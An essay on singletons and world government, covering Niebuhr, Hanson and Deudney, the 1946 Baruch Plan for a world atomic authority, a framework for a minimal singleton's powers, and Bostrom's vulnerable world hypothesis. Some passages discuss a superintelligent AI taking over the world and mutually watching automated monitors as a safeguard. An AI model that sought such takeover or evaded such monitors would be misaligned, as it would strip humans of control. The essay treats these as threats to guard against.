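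Many federalists of the time thought of government as a contract. The American states had signed a constitution in 1787 and become one country, so the nations of the world could presumably do the same. Niebuhr thought a constitution could organise an existing community but not create one. All human communities, he wrote, "had a long history of organic cohesion" before they set about changing themselves on purpose. The Americans of 1787 already shared a language and a legal tradition, and they had fought Britain together.

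A world government set up without a world community would have to hold together by other means. According to the entry on world government in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Niebuhr expected it to need authoritarian methods, which could lead to global tyranny. The argument therefore counts against the desirability of a world government as well as its feasibility, at least until such a community exists.

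Yunker quotes the political scientist Mark Amstutz on the resulting circular problem. The world needs a government to reduce the threat of war, a world government needs a world community, and nobody can build that community while states live under the threat of war.

Perhaps institutions and communities can grow together, a little at a time. Craig points out that large states have usually formed out of smaller groups that had different cultures and had fought one another, and that seventy years before he wrote, anyone who predicted a union of France and Germany would have seemed insane. But the European example supports this only in part, because members of the European Union still make their own decisions about defence, as Craig also notes, and a singleton would need that power most.

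It is also unclear how much community a *minimal* singleton would need. People who must pass tax laws together need a good deal of trust in each other, but people who only accept inspections of their reactors may need less. Niebuhr seems to have allowed for this, because in the same 1946 essay he raised the possibility of handing knowledge of the atomic bomb to some kind of world judicial body. Craig reports that by about 1960 Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau had concluded that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how the United States and the Soviet Union would ever agree to it. Niebuhr's argument is thus strong against founding a singleton by treaty among strangers, but it does not show that having no singleton is always best.

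### Hanson on decay

The economist Robin Hanson worries that a world government might decay as it ages. His Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?* contrasts biospheres and industries with many competing firms, which keep innovating, with single organisms, legal codes, empires and large computer programs, which tend to become rigid and eventually be replaced.

This happens in software, for example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, and each hasty change ties together parts that used to be separate. The next change then takes more work, because it disturbs more of the program. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but people nearly always end up throwing the program away and writing a new one.

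Nobody could replace a singleton that had decayed, because a singleton can defeat any challenger. It might also lose the skill to notice a new kind of weapon while it was still strong enough to crush its rivals.

Hanson's evidence is mostly analogy, and some of it is mixed. He cites a finding that a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. He later added a 2023 study that found premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. None of these firms or states was nearly as secure as a singleton would be, so they offer some evidence about whether a singleton would decay, but not about how long it could last afterwards.

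He ends with open questions, including whether it would be enough to keep global institutions very simple and modular, with few dependencies between them. A minimal singleton seems to fit that description, and the Rhine commission's survival for two centuries is mildly encouraging. How simple a singleton could stay probably depends on its function. A ban on one known weapon can remain much the same for decades, but an agency that must block any rival power has to keep up with every technology a rival might use, so its rules would tend to pile up.

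Even without a singleton, the whole world could make the same mistake. Hanson thinks officials and experts around the world already copy one another's policies on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, and are reluctant to stray far from the consensus.

Hanson's later post *Beware Competent World Govt* describes the opposite problem. He had assumed that a world government made from existing institutions would be incompetent and wouldn't last. But he also advocates futarchy, in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to reach them, and he came to think it might govern a whole world quite well. If such a government's goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents in the meantime, it might be very good at stopping rivals while its culture drifted comfortably towards extinction. A singleton whose chief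 function was to block rivals would come close to this description, and more competence would only make the situation harder to escape.

### Deudney and mutual restraint

Kant and Hanson worry about an agency at the top that nobody can check. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney looks for security without such an agency. He argues that technology has made global union necessary, but he wants one whose members restrain each other.

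Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book, distinguishes Deudney's "negarchy" from anarchy, in which no authority creates order, and hierarchy, in which order comes from subordination. In a negarchy, order comes from restraints the members place on each other. Deudney's theory addresses both war between states and despotism within them. His historical example, in the earlier article *The Philadelphian system*, is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. Its states kept their own militias and most of the powers of government, while the federal government was small and split into branches that could obstruct one another.

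In a passage that Yunker quotes, Deudney would leave states in place and add a system of nuclear containment and restraint, extending what states have learned from arms control. He contrasts this approach with that of the older "one worlders", who wanted to concentrate nuclear weapons in a world state and disarm everybody else. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, he now regards the hierarchical world state as impractical and "conceptually dead".

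Whether this is an alternative to a singleton depends partly on the definition. Since Bostrom counts even a stable alliance as a singleton, he would probably count a negarchy that worked perfectly. The substantive disagreement is over whether some body should be able to act against all its members at once. Deudney wants to prevent that, while Finletter and Clark thought it essential.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a member could decide to ignore the restraints. The political theorist Alexander Wendt, whom Craig discusses, calls this the problem of "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". Deudney's own example ends in 1861, when eleven states were leaving the Union, and it took a war and a stronger federal government to bring them back. Seventy-four years is a respectable record, but a similar breakdown among nuclear powers could end humanity. Inoguchi also doesn't see how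 existing nuclear powers would be persuaded to give up their weapons in the first place without the violence and rigid hierarchy that Deudney wants to avoid.

### Whether a coherent singleton could exist

An essayist in the magazine Palladium (2023) thinks the whole dispute rests on a mistake, because a singleton, or at least one with a single will and stable values, is impossible. The essay mainly attacks the idea, common among people who work on AI safety, that a superintelligent machine might take over the world and impose its goals for ever.

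The essayist argues that when an agency succeeds in changing the world, it destroys the conditions in which its values made sense. Eighteenth-century Americans, for example, had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but its success has made the idea ambiguous. Any large agency also needs departments, which develop conflicting interests. Armies, intelligence services and industries cooperate when an outside enemy forces them to. A singleton has no outside enemy, so its factions would compete for power over each other, and some would eventually fight.

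Some AI researchers hoped that machines could read each other's source code and prove that they would cooperate. The essayist replies that theorems, including those of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself, and suggests that the obstacle to unity may be mathematical.

The least convincing part of this case relies on theorems about what a system can prove about itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to construct simple programs that read each other's code and cooperate. These are toy programs in a toy game, but they show that the theorems do not rule out such cooperation. Governments have also always kept order without proving anything about their own consistency.

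The point about factions is better, though it seems to apply most to a singleton with many departments. An agency with one or two functions would have fewer factions to reconcile and would need stable views only about those functions. Even if the essay is right, its conclusion is not very reassuring, because an agency that held the world's only serious weapons and then fell apart would leave them to its quarrelling factions.

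### Substitutes for a singleton in AI

Opponents of a singleton still have to explain what would prevent arms races and stop one actor from pulling far ahead of the rest. Several have tried to answer this for advanced AI, and their answers depend on different assumptions about the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed for attack compared with defence at a given level of technology.

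Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, air filtering, early detection of epidemics and software that engineers can prove secure. Where defence is easy, small groups can protect themselves without a powerful ruler. He gives mountainous Switzerland as one example. He assumes that people can shift the balance between attack and defence by choosing what to build first.

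Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had made a related argument in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They argue that if engineers knew enough to give the first superintelligent machine the right goals, they would also know enough to stop it from taking over, and could distribute its abilities among many owners with different aims. They compare the hope for a perfectly good machine to the old search for a perfect dictator.

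For weapons made of germs or molecular machines, however, they think a good defence would need very intensive monitoring. They suggest automatic watchers that also watch each other and reveal information to humans only if somebody crosses an agreed tripwire. The network would have "an effective monopoly of force" and would act at once against any faulty watcher. No office would run it, yet by Bostrom's broad definition it looks very much like a minimal singleton. They also admit that one side might finish the design early and strike first, and they see no simple answer to that.

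A singleton advocate would reply to Buterin that a defence can improve after a failure only if enough people survive it. Filters and vaccines that stop nine plagues out of ten are very valuable if the tenth kills a million people, but nearly worthless if it kills everyone. Buterin seems to accept part of this, since in a January 2025 follow-up he suggested, as a last resort, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

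*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, relies on deterrence. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. This works only if sabotage is easier than protection, which is nearly the reverse of Buterin's assumption. Good cyberdefences, buried data centres or training spread over many sites would all weaken the threat, so this kind of deterrence might no longer work in a world that followed Buterin's advice thoroughly.

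Critics, including analysts at the research organisation RAND, soon objected that rivals might not detect a dangerous project in time, and that threatening preventive attacks could worsen a crisis. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 that deterrence has never required perfectly clear red lines.

An advocate of a singleton can still reply that deterrence must succeed every year. If it had a one per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a century would be about 37 per cent. Craig quotes the novelist Martin Amis as saying that nuclear deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan", which is roughly from now until the death of the sun. If a rival's project escaped detection, it might also produce a singleton that nobody else had helped to design.

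Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the fear of a sudden takeover that motivates much of the case for a singleton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They oppose non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because knowledge of how to build it spreads easily and enforcement would require drastic measures. They add that relying on a few providers would create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, strengthening many separate defences and the capacity to recover.

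This argument requires that defenders get the new tools about as quickly as attackers and that no single attack does irreparable damage, but not that defence takes fewer resources than attack everywhere. Supporters of a singleton will deny that the damage can always be repaired, since a society has to survive an attack to recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on AI progress being slow enough in practice to leave time for adjustment. In a joint essay later that year with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster change, they agreed that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

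A bad singleton, like a catastrophe in a multipolar world, might allow no second try, so the choice depends on which is more likely. An offence-defence balance that favours defence makes a multipolar catastrophe less likely, but it does not make an existing singleton's rulers behave better. If attack becomes so easy that a handful of people could kill billions, the risks of a singleton may be worth taking, and Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that their defences could work the first time.

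## The Baruch Plan for a world atomic authority

No narrow world authority has ever operated, but the United States formally proposed one in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The proposed body was meant to stop any nation from making them. The proposal is known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it at the United Nations. Most of its ideas came from a small board of consultants, who first considered inspections but eventually proposed an agency that would own mines and factories.

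### From a declaration to a board of consultants

On 15 November 1945, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada issued a joint declaration on atomic energy. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1945), they agreed that there could be no adequate military defence against the new weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. They offered to exchange basic science at once, but would share the details of industrial production only when enforceable safeguards existed. They asked for a UN commission to propose such safeguards and to work in stages, so that each success would build confidence for the next stage.

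The three leaders also admitted that no safeguards could guarantee protection against a nation bent on aggression, and that only preventing war would give complete protection. Clark and Finletter would have agreed. The commission's terms also covered other weapons of mass destruction, but its work centred on atomic energy.

The Soviet Union accepted the idea in December, and the UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. The American government needed a policy to present there. Dean Acheson, the second most senior official at the State Department, chaired a committee on the question, and the committee appointed five consultants. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three company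 executives.

### Why inspection was not enough

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (the Acheson–Lilienthal Report), started with the same idea as most people, a treaty banning atomic weapons and inspectors to enforce it. After seven weeks of work, the consultants unanimously concluded that such a system offered no prospect of security.

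Their first reason was that many of the steps toward atomic power are also steps toward a bomb. A country could mine uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium for peaceful purposes, then decide to make weapons. Inspectors would therefore have to judge the intentions behind lawful work at every stage from the ore to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The board cited an estimate that a single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank, and somebody would also have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

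The inspectors would also soon fall behind. If they did no atomic research themselves, they could not recognise a new kind of factory, though the people hiding it would know exactly how it worked. The board doubted that talented people would want the job. It compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the Prohibition squads, and expected foreigners inspecting factories to be as unwelcome in America as anywhere else.

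The reason the board stressed most was national rivalry. Under a simple ban, every nation could lawfully build up the mines, reactors and stocks that would shorten its path to a bomb. Its neighbours would notice and have reason to cheat out of fear, even if they had meant to comply.

### Why the authority had to own the mines

The board proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national hands. A new Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and do all the mining. Any other mine would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The board thought inspectors would spot an illegal mine much more easily than they would catch a legal one breaking the rules.

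This reasoning depended on uranium being the only substance found in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can be turned into bomb material only with the help of uranium. As far as geologists knew, rich deposits of either occurred only in special conditions, so the area to watch was limited. The board granted that if people could get atomic energy out of clay or iron, the problem would be vastly more difficult.

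The consultants' one large mistake about the physics was to think that fusion, the process that powers the sun, was out of reach on Earth for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. But the hydrogen bombs that nations have built use a uranium or plutonium explosion to set off the fusion, so control of uranium would have covered them too.

Owning the plants would also solve the problem of competence, because an authority that designed reactors could attract good scientists. It could lay out its plants so that any theft would be easy to spot. It would research atomic explosives, which would be illegal for anyone else, so that it would be the first to know if some other material became dangerous.

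The Authority would not have had an army, and the board expected any guards at its plants to be little more than a token. The Authority would spread plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar facilities and time to respond. The final protection was therefore national rearmament. Although the Authority would have had wide powers over one industry, it would not have been a singleton by either of Bostrom's definitions, because a great power could have defied it.

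### What nations would keep

The board called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were getting raw material, producing plutonium or bomb-grade uranium, and turning it into a weapon. Nations and private firms could do everything else under fairly light licensing, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually operating certain power stations.

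The plan for power stations depended on denaturing their uranium and plutonium fuel, which meant mixing in an isotope that spoiled it for explosives but left it usable for power. Isotopes of an element are atoms of different weight that behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so removing the unwanted one would take a large and conspicuous industrial effort. The Authority would denature the fuel and lease it to national power stations. The board thought a government that seized the fuel from one of them might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

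Denaturing was meant to delay any use of the fuel in weapons, so that the Authority could leave part of the industry to others. But the Authority had to make the fuel in its own reactors, which would also produce power. The board estimated that these would produce about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe reactors others could operate, so the Authority would have run roughly half of any large atomic power industry.

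Scientists soon criticised the board for relying on denaturing, as did General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, even though he had signed the report's covering letter. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these negotiations written for people who work on AI governance, describes denaturing as a speculative fix that did not work out. That is fair for plutonium but a little harsh for uranium, because most nuclear power stations today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. A country with its own enrichment plant can, however, concentrate it further.

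### Baruch's additions

Truman made Baruch the American representative on the commission largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed the plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946. Finletter wrongly dates the presentation to July in his lecture. The full speech is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

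Baruch kept the Authority, its research and its control of dangerous plants, but was vaguer about who would do the mining. Zaidi and Dafoe think he wanted to leave more of it to private industry. He added a list of offences that would bring "immediate, swift, and sure punishment":

- having or using an atomic bomb
- having or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the Authority's plants or those it had licensed
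- wilfully interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without a licence

Baruch also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg. He argued that speed was essential because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto any punishment. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to make atomic weapons. This would have made the Authority look more like a singleton, since no state could have legally blocked it. But the Authority would have had no force of its own, so punishing a great power would have required other great powers to go to war.

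The third addition concerned the staged handover, in which the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its technical knowledge only after an adequate system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Meanwhile the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the Americans could learn what the Soviets had and then abandon the process without giving up much. Part of the arrangement predated Baruch, since the consultants had also made raw materials the Authority's first job and had left open when American bomb production would end.

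Baruch hoped that the authority would grow beyond its single function of atomic control, just as a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. He said that countries giving up winning weapons would also want a guarantee against biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps against war itself.

### The powers that one function brought with it

The table shows what the consultants, and then Baruch, thought the Authority would need to prevent atomic bombs.

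| Power | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Own or lease all useful uranium and thorium deposits, and mine and refine the ore | Any other mine would then be a warning |
| Survey any region, repeatedly if necessary | A hidden deposit could supply a secret programme |
| Build and run all uranium enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and own what they produce | These plants can make material for bombs |
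| Carry out all research on atomic explosives | The Authority had to recognise new dangers first |
| Run laboratories and promote peaceful uses | It needed able staff and up-to-date knowledge |
| Obtain technical secrets from its members | It could not run the plants without them |
| Sell electricity, heat and by-products | Its reactors would produce these anyway |
| Decide which mines to work, and settle costs and compensation | It would be the only lawful producer |
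| Decide where plants and stockpiles go | No nation should gain an advantage by seizing them |
| License other reactors, approve their designs, lease their fuel and inspect them | A builder could make a safe reactor dangerous by changing it |
| Revise the line between safe and dangerous work | New discoveries would move it |
| Ask an international court to seek access to suspected sites | Some secret work might be outside the Authority's normal reach |
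| Have offenders punished without a veto (Baruch) | A slow response might come too late |
| Take precedence over national atomic agencies where necessary (Baruch) | National rules might obstruct its own |

None of these powers concerns income tax, migration, religion or the ordinary courts, so the Authority would have left most of life alone. Within the atomic industry, though, it would have been owner, operator, regulator, researcher and seller. It could have stayed out of other industries because atomic technology depended on one scarce metal. If people could build a dangerous technology from common materials, a similar authority might have to watch far more of the economy.

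Some powers on the list were less necessary than others. The duty to promote peaceful uses was partly a way of attracting good staff, and higher pay might have worked nearly as well. But the consultants tried to keep the list short. They warned against "overexpansion" and wanted nations to produce medical isotopes themselves, even where the Authority could have done so.

### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June 1946 with a draft treaty that reversed the Baruch Plan's order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Two committees under the Security Council would then work on sharing scientific information and ensuring compliance. The veto would remain, and each state would punish offenders under its own laws. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that the Security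 Council could also impose sanctions. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

The Soviet government also objected that the Authority would intrude on its national economy. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that his country could not hand the fate of its economy to that body. This fear was reasonable, because many people in the 1940s expected atomic energy to become a major source of power, and under the American plan a foreign-controlled body would have owned about half of that industry. It would have chosen sites partly to preserve a military balance, so a region might have lost a power station for reasons unrelated to its needs. The American consultants had asked how an international agency could dispose of so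 much electricity inside a national economy, but had offered no detailed answer.

The objection was especially strong for the Soviet Union, which planned its economy centrally and could expect to be outvoted. The commission eventually voted ten to nothing, with two abstentions. Baruch had taken care to reassure American businesses, promising as little interference as possible with private and corporate arrangements.

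The Soviet alternative was much weaker as a security measure because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could reliably check whether the Soviets were building some. The Soviet objection about electricity may have been sincere, but Stalin was also committed to building his own bomb, which gave him a strong motive to keep foreigners out.

At the end of December 1946, the commission adopted its first report, which followed the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it was the commission's.) According to a news report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko was already renewing his demand for an early ban and expected to fight the removal of the veto in the Security Council, where the commission's report went next.

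In 1947 the Soviet government conceded a little by proposing periodic inspection of declared facilities, but it still rejected international ownership. By the spring of 1948 the commission had given up. According to the Security Council's record of its debate on the commission's third report, Dmitry Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine attacked an American proposal to suspend the commission's work, which most of the commission's members supported. In a statement in the same debate, published by the United Nations, the Soviet Union complained that in almost two years the commission could at least have produced a treaty banning the weapons. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution approving the majority's plan. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that November, but the Soviet Union still refused it, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

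### Why the plan failed

Some of Baruch's contemporaries blamed the plan's failure on the dispute over the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, all thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Baruch had pressed his position on the veto so hard in public that he could not easily retreat. Dropping it would probably have removed an irritation but not produced an agreement, because the two sides still disagreed about who should give up what first.

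Wallace had a stronger complaint about the stages. He said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking them to show both at the start. However the plan was drafted, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them a great deal about a weaker and very secretive country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

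American support was also thin. Many officials thought their monopoly would last for years, and Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Others wanted the bomb because the Soviet army in Europe was much larger than theirs. Groves and like-minded opponents thought the United States could safely give up atomic weapons only after war had been abolished. An authority limited to atomic weapons was therefore too narrow for the country that had to give up the most. Adler made a similar argument against a body that controlled atomic bombs and left armies alone.

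Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They think better organisation in Washington would not have saved the plan, and that success would have needed very different conditions, such as Stalin's death in 1945, much less rivalry in Europe, or two countries of roughly equal strength.

They are probably right, though they acknowledge that the Soviet evidence is thinner than the American. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and explained that Stalin understood that "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". His testimony shows that neither leader trusted the other to disarm, but it is weaker evidence about what Stalin would have done if he had believed the American offer.

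The causes Zaidi and Dafoe list all concern getting rivals to set up such an authority. They do not show whether it would have worked, or stayed within its limits, once it existed.

### Inspection without ownership

The regime that followed was much more modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful atomic energy and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five nuclear powers kept their bombs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to build any and accepted the agency's inspections, in return for recognition of their right to civilian atomic energy. A member can leave on three months' notice.

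The agency therefore lacks nearly all the powers that the Americans thought essential in 1946. It doesn't own the world's mines or enrichment plants, and it cannot punish anyone. It can report a violation to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have their vetoes. Perhaps the nearest thing to the proposed Authority is a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, where the agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel since 2019 for countries whose supplies fail.

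The consultants foresaw some of the weaknesses of this system. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 war. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later. Engineers also developed centrifuges that enrich uranium in buildings much smaller than the giant plants of 1946. The consultants had thought this possible but unlikely.

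The system has still done better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and by the early 2020s there were nine. Inspection is only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American security guarantees instead.

The consultants were too pessimistic about inspection if the aim is to keep the number of nuclear powers small. But their aim was to have none, and nothing since has refuted their verdict for that aim. The same function can require different powers depending on how strictly people define success. An authority that must prevent every atomic bomb may have to own the mines. If a few failures are tolerable, inspectors and diplomatic pressure may be enough, though the existing nuclear powers then keep enough weapons to destroy much of the world.

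Advanced AI has led recent writers to revisit the plan, mainly as a reason to be cautious about copying it. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit everyone, and recommends making such concessions easier. It treats the American–Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s, which left both arsenals in place, as a more encouraging example.

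An AI version of the Authority would also face a stronger form of the Soviet objection. In 1946 the atomic industry consisted of a few government plants, its commercial value was uncertain, and the Authority could have taken over most of it before it grew. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies already develop AI and use it throughout the economy, and that controlling the nuclear supply chain seems to disrupt industry less than controlling AI would.

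## How to list and separate the functions of a minimal singleton

The Baruch Plan gave its Authority a single job, and the job brought more than a dozen powers with it. Advocates of a singleton or a world government have proposed at least eight jobs in all:

- preserving its own supremacy
- blocking weapons of mass destruction
- blocking rival powers
- preventing war between states
- protecting resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space
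- limiting runaway reproduction, especially by minds that can copy themselves
- securing basic rights for everyone
- funding itself

Two of these are not really separate functions. A rival power is by definition an agent that can challenge the singleton's supremacy, or soon will be able to, so blocking it is part of preserving supremacy. The other part is internal, such as stopping a mutiny among the singleton's own officers. Funding is a means to the other functions, since nobody would set up a singleton just to collect money. Removing these two leaves six functions.

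### Three ways to count

A drafter could change even the number six by choosing to count functions by the harm prevented, the means used or the legal power held. "Prevent existential catastrophe" is one function if we count harms. If we count means, it becomes dozens, including dismantling warheads, guarding enriched uranium, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking asteroids, each of which needs different experts and imposes on people in different ways. If we count legal powers, it may shrink to one again, since a general power to forbid dangerous activities would cover nearly everything.

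A single legal power can have a very broad scope. A short clause in the United States Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and Congress has used it to limit how much wheat a farmer may grow to feed his own animals and to ban racial discrimination in restaurants.

The same singleton can look tiny if advocates count the harms it prevents and huge if critics count the means it uses. Harms are probably the best basis for a mandate, because people want to prevent them and the means go out of date. But we can infer little from a short list of harms about how much the singleton would interfere. Adding a function may also require less extra inspection than it seems, because inspectors already looking for hidden bombs can look for hidden tanks on the same visit.

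### A test for entailed powers

The set of powers that the singleton's functions require is a better guide to its size. A function requires a power if the singleton cannot perform the function reliably enough without that power.

The required reliability matters here as much as it did for nuclear inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 groups try to build a weapon over a century and the singleton has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, two will succeed. That is a good result if the weapon is a lorry bomb. If it is a germ that could kill billions, the singleton will probably fail, because its chance of stopping all 200 is only about 13 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it could let through no more than about one attempt in 20,000. Raising the required reliability can add to the entailed powers but never remove any, because it can rule out methods that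 were good enough before but cannot add new ones.

Some powers can replace each other. A singleton might slow the copying of minds by licensing copies or by taxing them. Neither power is entailed, since the other might be enough, but the singleton needs at least one of them. Anyone applying the test has to check combinations of powers as well as single ones.

The singleton also does not need to hold every power that its function requires. If national police can search laboratories well enough, the singleton only has to check that they do so and step in when a state fails to search them.

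Some entailed powers are likely to last longer than others. Some follow from the meaning of the function, as the power to defeat challengers follows from supremacy. Others are necessary only with present technology. A singleton that had to prevent engineered plagues would need to inspect laboratories today, but cheap detectors and very fast vaccines might make the inspections unnecessary.

Powers that are merely convenient, usually including taxation, fail the test. A singleton needs an income and must be able to stop its members from cutting off its funding, but it could draw on an endowment or sell electricity, as the atomic Authority would have done.

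The table applies the test to six powers: to inspect (find out what others are doing), forbid (make binding rules), seize (take things or people by force), license (require permission in advance), tax (compel payment) and adjudicate (settle disputes with binding effect). "Always" means the function requires the power by definition, and "now" means the function requires it with present technology. "Substitute" means the singleton needs at least one of the powers with that label.

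| Function | Inspect | Forbid | Seize | License | Tax | Adjudicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve supremacy, including against rival powers | Now | Convenient | Always | Disputed | Convenient | Convenient |
| Block weapons of mass destruction | Now | Always | Now | Now | Convenient | Convenient |
| Prevent war between states | Now | Always | Now | Convenient | Convenient | Disputed |
| Protect unclaimed resources | Now | Always | Now | Convenient | Convenient | Always, if it shares them out |
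| Limit runaway reproduction | Now | Substitute | Now | Substitute | Substitute | Convenient |
| Secure basic rights | Now | Always | Now | Convenient | Depends on the rights | Always |

These entries are judgements, and several are debatable. Two large questions are whether preventing rival powers means capping other agents' compute, wealth and growth, and whether the copying of digital minds needs regulating at all. The dispute about adjudication, which Borgese started, is over whether peace requires justice. Protecting a right to vote would require little of a singleton, but protecting a right to a decent income might require it to tax.

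The inspection column is the least informative because "inspection" covers very different activities. A few satellites can detect an army, and telescopes might detect a mining fleet on an asteroid, but neither would detect a pathogen in someone's garage.

How soon any "now" entry could disappear depends on the offence-defence balance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defence, because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and nobody can deter terrorists who are willing to die. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and adds that AI may increase it. If so, a singleton that had to prevent plagues would need its inspectors for some time.

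### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A single row of the table can include threats that call for different powers. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back in the urn.

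His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

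He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

For the Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over eight thousand people today, would be willing to use such a weapon and could not be deterred by punishment. Police would therefore have to catch them while they were still preparing. In the "High-tech Panopticon", his deliberately sinister illustration of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review whatever it flags. He estimates that the system would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

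In a **Type-2a ("safe first strike")** vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can cause the disaster, but they have strong reasons to do it. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each nuclear power might conclude that it had to strike first. A global authority could order the nuclear powers to dismantle their weapons, send inspectors to check, and perhaps keep some weapons itself in case anyone cheated. Watching ordinary citizens would do little good and might make things worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

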